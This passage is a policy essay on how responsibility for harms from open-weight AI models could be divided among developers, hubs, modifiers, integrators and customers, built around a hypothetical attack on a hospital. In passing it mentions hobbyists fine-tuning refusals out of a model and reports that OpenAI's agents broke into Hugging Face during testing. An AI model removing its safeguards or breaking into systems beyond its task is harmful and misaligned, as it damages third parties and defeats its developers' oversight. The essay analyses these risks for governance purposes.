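A developer gives up most of its control over a model by publishing the weights. If responsibility depended only on who had control at the time of the harm, a company could escape it by releasing the model. Buytaert avoids this by treating the release as a decision for which the developer remains responsible. He also accepts that the best argument for restricting a release is that it can't be undone. He would let a government block one if there is clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

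Few releases would meet both conditions. Buytaert uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparably systemic harm, so a break-in at one hospital would not count. The second condition is not met whenever a developer in another country is about to publish a similar model. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed his threshold, though he expected one to do so eventually.

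Buytaert's list of duties also leaves out the modifier. Under his principle, the hobbyist should answer for removing the refusals because the hobbyist controlled that decision, but Buytaert does not say what the law should require of such a person beforehand.

### Tests before release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Developers would test for cyber、biological and alignment risks, the last of which come from a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. He denies wanting to ban open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

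He argues that because an open-weight release is irreversible, developers can act fully on a test's findings only before release. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency* reports an earlier version of the proposal, in which third parties would test models above a computing threshold and the authorities could block or reverse a release. Reversal works for a closed model, but an open-weight developer needs to make the right decision before releasing the weights.

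Özcan and colleagues would go further and make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Developers currently follow no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Petropoulos and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed for extra tests in 2025. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. These researchers propose a tiered system in which more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions, and developers might share some weights only with verified users for approved purposes.

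Restricted sharing would keep some benefits of open weights, such as letting a hospital run a model on its own computers, but a verified user could still leak the files.

The risk of serious incidents during testing is a good reason to regulate testing, but it does not make a dangerous open-weight release any safer. Some critics think Amodei is focusing on the wrong risk. The programmer antirez expects the first serious AI incident to happen inside a leading laboratory while staff are testing a new model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

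Others worry about competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Amodei's position defensible in principle but hints that it suits a well-funded laboratory. Anthropic sells closed models, and its smaller rivals would find expensive tests harder to afford. Amodei would address this by exempting less capable models, including most from startups and universities.

A harder problem is that testing requirements in one country do not bind developers in another. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it would also benefit China. Cooperation on hacking seems less likely, since governments hack each other.

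### Rules for the people who modify models

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, examine whether the law should regulate modifiers directly. They define a modifier as anyone who fine-tunes another developer's model or otherwise changes it, including by building software that lets it act as an agent. Both the hobbyist and the startup would therefore count.

They compare three approaches, which governments could combine:

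| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | Authorities can act directly against a dangerous change | There are many modifiers, and small ones may give up or ignore the rules |
| Make original developers reduce the risks of modification | Authorities supervise a few well-resourced companies | Developers cannot foresee every change, and may forbid useful ones |
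| Clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance | The government avoids imposing a large new set of rules | People may ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove carelessness |

Direct regulation is attractive in the hospital case because it reaches the person who removed the refusals. It would also close a loophole. If only original developers had duties, a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself.

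Many of the duties that Williams and colleagues consider for original developers depend on keeping the model on a server. These include vetting customers, limiting how much customers fine-tune the model and cutting off those who remove its safeguards. An open-weight developer can still test likely modifications, publish information about safe limits and leave a safety margin for later improvements.

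That margin might need to be large. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools. Most of the methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The developer in the hospital example used 3 × 10²⁴ operations. With a fivefold margin, it would have to treat that figure as 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities.

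To avoid regulating thousands of harmless modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest asking up to three questions:

1. Is the original model covered by the rules for developers? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to the safeguards? If so, the modifier has duties.
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a large gain in dangerous abilities?

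A modifier who met these conditions would have to register with an authority, then show either that the change did not raise the risk too much or that other measures kept the risk under control. Modifiers might be exempt if the developer had shown that the model was not dangerous even without safeguards.

This would work far better for uncensored models than the EU's one-third threshold, because the second question is about what the modifier did, not how much computing it took. If the hospital model were covered, the hobbyist would have duties after a few minutes of fine-tuning. But it would be almost impossible for the hobbyist to comply, because they could not keep a published file in a restricted environment or stop others from removing a new safeguard. In practice, the rule would forbid most people from publishing uncensored copies of covered models.

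A registration rule would be hard to enforce. Honest modifiers would register, but many others would not, because they can publish under a pseudonym or live in a country without the rule. Even so, a clear rule would give hubs a reason to remove unregistered copies, which would have more effect than pursuing each uploader.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance rather than direct regulation. They would then require original developers to consider likely modifications, and add duties for modifiers only if these measures left too much risk. They note that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are scarce, perhaps because the link is so hard to prove.

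### Open release and stronger defences

Many technology companies want fewer restrictions on publication. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Hugging Face and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

The signatories admit that modified versions of a model are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose banning open weights, mainly because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

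Hugging Face's trouble investigating its own break-in supports the point about defenders. Special access for vetted defenders could meet the same need, but the developer would then decide who qualifies.

Amodei doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His clearest example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Defenders may fare better in cybersecurity, because a model that finds a flaw can also help repair it. But hospitals still have to install the repair, and many run old systems they cannot easily take offline.

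Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that some signatories, such as Nvidia, have a commercial interest. That does not make their arguments wrong, any more than Anthropic's interest in closed models makes Amodei's wrong.

The letter's larger gap is that it does not propose who should pay when an open-weight model contributes to harm. If publishers have no special duties, victims bear the loss unless the attacker or a careless company can pay. Waiting for demonstrated harm also means that the first victims are hurt before the danger is proven, and by then the weights are already public.

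Stronger defences would help under any of these proposals. Petropoulos and colleagues want tougher cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders to supplement controls on release.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists often favour placing liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent or reduce a harm most cheaply. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) explains that the aim is to discourage harm without discouraging useful activity. It applies the test to a financial firm that breaks securities law while using a general-purpose model, and concludes that the firm is probably better placed than the model's developer to prevent the violation.

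In the hospital case, the customer could have prevented the harm at no cost by not attacking. Criminal law already punishes the customer, so the question is which other parties should also have a reason to prevent such harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will use the startup's agent for a break-in that causes $50 million in damage, which makes the expected loss $1 million. These figures and the others below are invented.

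| Who acts | Precaution | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Cost per dollar avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Keeps the altered copy private | $1,000 in lost enjoyment | $50,000 | $0.02 |
| Startup | Lets the agent probe only networks that the customer has proved it controls | $100,000 | $600,000 | $0.17 |
| Developer | Tests a copy without refusals and leaves some hacking practice out of training | $2 million | $300,000 | $6.67 |

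The hobbyist can act most easily, by keeping their copy private, but this achieves little when thousands of other copies exist. The startup can act the next most easily and prevents far more of the harm.

The developer looks like a poor choice because the table counts only one product. Its precaution would protect people from every product built on the model, while each startup would have to pay for its own controls. If 40 startups sold similar agents, the developer's $2 million would avoid $12 million in expected losses. That is 17 cents per dollar of loss avoided, the same as for the startups. With more than 40, the developer could prevent the losses more cheaply. Its precaution would also cover people who run the model at home without a startup's product.

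Under the test, responsibility therefore depends on where the danger comes from. The company that connected a model to its tools is usually the party that can most cheaply prevent dangers caused by how it did so. The developer is often that party when the danger comes from the model itself and appears in many products.

Making only one party responsible can also leave worthwhile precautions untaken. In the table, the hobbyist and the startup could each prevent more harm than their precautions cost, so society would be better off if both acted. This supports Buytaert's idea of spreading duties, at least where one precaution does not make another unnecessary.

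### What if the cheapest preventer cannot pay?

Liability changes people's behaviour only if they expect to pay. Lawfare calls a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Such a party has too little reason to be careful, and its victims do not receive full compensation.

Anonymity makes this worse. Suppose that investigators would identify the hobbyist one time in ten and that the hobbyist has $20,000. Before publishing, the hobbyist's expected bill is:

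2% × 10% × $20,000 = $40

The hobbyist would lose enjoyment worth $1,000 by keeping the model private, so the threat of a lawsuit does not deter release. Higher damages would not help either, because the hobbyist could not pay them.

The same problem can affect a real company. If the startup has only $5 million, its expected bill is $100,000, a tenth of the expected harm. Restricting the agent would cost $100,000 and reduce the chance of a break-in from 2% to 0.8%, which would lower the expected bill to $40,000. The startup would save only $60,000, so if it cared only about money, it would skip the precaution, even though restricting the agent would save everyone else far more than $100,000.

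Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the startup had to carry $50 million of cover, an insurer would expect to pay $1 million without the precaution and $400,000 with it. Apart from the insurer's own costs, restricting the agent should lower the premium by about $600,000. This would work only if the insurer could estimate the risk, which is difficult with so few past cases. It would not work for the hobbyist, because an authority cannot make an unknown person buy insurance.

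A hub could help by checking the identity of people who publish uncensored versions of highly capable models. Lawmakers could encourage this by making the hub liable for a harmful upload if it had not identified the uploader, though in the United States they would probably have to change Section 230 first. An identified hobbyist would have more reason to be careful but could still pay the hospital only $20,000.

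The remaining option is to make the developer pay any damages the modifier cannot. A closed developer could pass the cost on by charging risky customers more or requiring them to buy insurance. An open-weight developer gives its model away to strangers, so it cannot charge them for the risk they create. Liability would work like a tax on releasing the model. That might be welcome for a model with dangerous hacking skills, but it could also stop a university from publishing a useful one.

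Even a large developer could not cover the damages from a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Lawfare adds that the race to release advanced models first makes the problem worse. For harms on that scale, the threat of liability is a weak substitute for testing beforehand, so the argument for placing responsibility on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost supports part of Amodei's proposal.

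### When the developer is beyond reach

In 2026, American politicians faced a version of this problem with Chinese open-weight models. US authorities cannot easily inspect a Chinese company before it publishes a model, or make it pay compensation afterwards.

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July (Fortune, 2026), the debate intensified. Officials had been considering cybersecurity warnings, use of the Entity List (an export-control blacklist) and restrictions on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Besides raising safety concerns, they accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation and feared that American businesses would come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

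Amodei argued that banning American companies from using these models would do little about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead restrict sales of advanced chips to China and act against large-scale distillation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher and former White House technology adviser, had a different objection, telling Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

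Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the United States had not banned Chinese models from commercial use. Members of Congress had instead proposed limits on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would also cover "derivative models", including fine-tuned, distilled, quantised and merged versions. Neither had become law by then. Another bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

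A rule that covers derivatives stops a supplier from avoiding a ban by renaming a model, but someone has to prove where the model came from. Comparing weights does not reveal distillation, so applying the rule to distilled models would depend heavily on honest record-keeping.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The committees compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace, and warned that altered copies of a model are much harder to find than equipment. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' recommendations include an AI bill of materials, a standard for where models come from,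 and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

These measures would give integrators a reason to check what they build on, but they would not stop attackers. The committees describe breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models American companies may use would not have prevented those attacks.

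Blacklisting a developer does not remove its weights from circulation either. The company behind GLM-5.3 was already on the Entity List when it published the model. Chip controls work earlier, by making the next model harder to train. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on selling AI chips to data centres abroad. Such rules apply whether or not a model has good safeguards, and they do not affect models already released.

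The Chinese government can regulate these developers directly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. This resembles tiered release, though a review designed to protect China's security might not cover risks elsewhere, such as those to a hospital in Ohio. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers had predicted a crackdown since January 2025, yet Chinese companies kept publishing weights.

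### What each proposal would require in the hospital case

None of these writers discussed the hospital example, so some entries in the table below are inferences from their general positions. The table is for a model capable enough to fall under the proposed rules, and it leaves out duties under existing law.

| Actor | Duties follow control (Buytaert) | Tests and tiered release (Amodei; Özcan and colleagues) | Rules for modifiers (options from Williams and colleagues) | Open release (industry letter) |
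|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model and answer for the decision to release it | Pass safety tests first; withhold or restrict the weights if the risk is too high | Assess likely modifications and publish safe limits | No special limit on publishing |
| Hub | Show where the altered copy came from and check that its files are intact | Under tiered release, give restricted weights only to verified users | No firm duty; perhaps follow voluntary guidance | No new duty |
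| Hobbyist | Answer for removing the refusals | No separate duty | Register, then show that the risk is acceptable or under control | No new duty unless evidence of real harm justifies one |
| Startup | Limit the agent's permissions, keep logs and require approval for risky steps | No separate duty | Register and control the risk if its own changes make the model too dangerous | No new duty unless evidence of real harm justifies one |
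| Customer | Answer for the attack | Answer for the attack | Answer for the attack | Answer for the attack |
| Hospital | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty | Strengthen its own defences, with help from open models |
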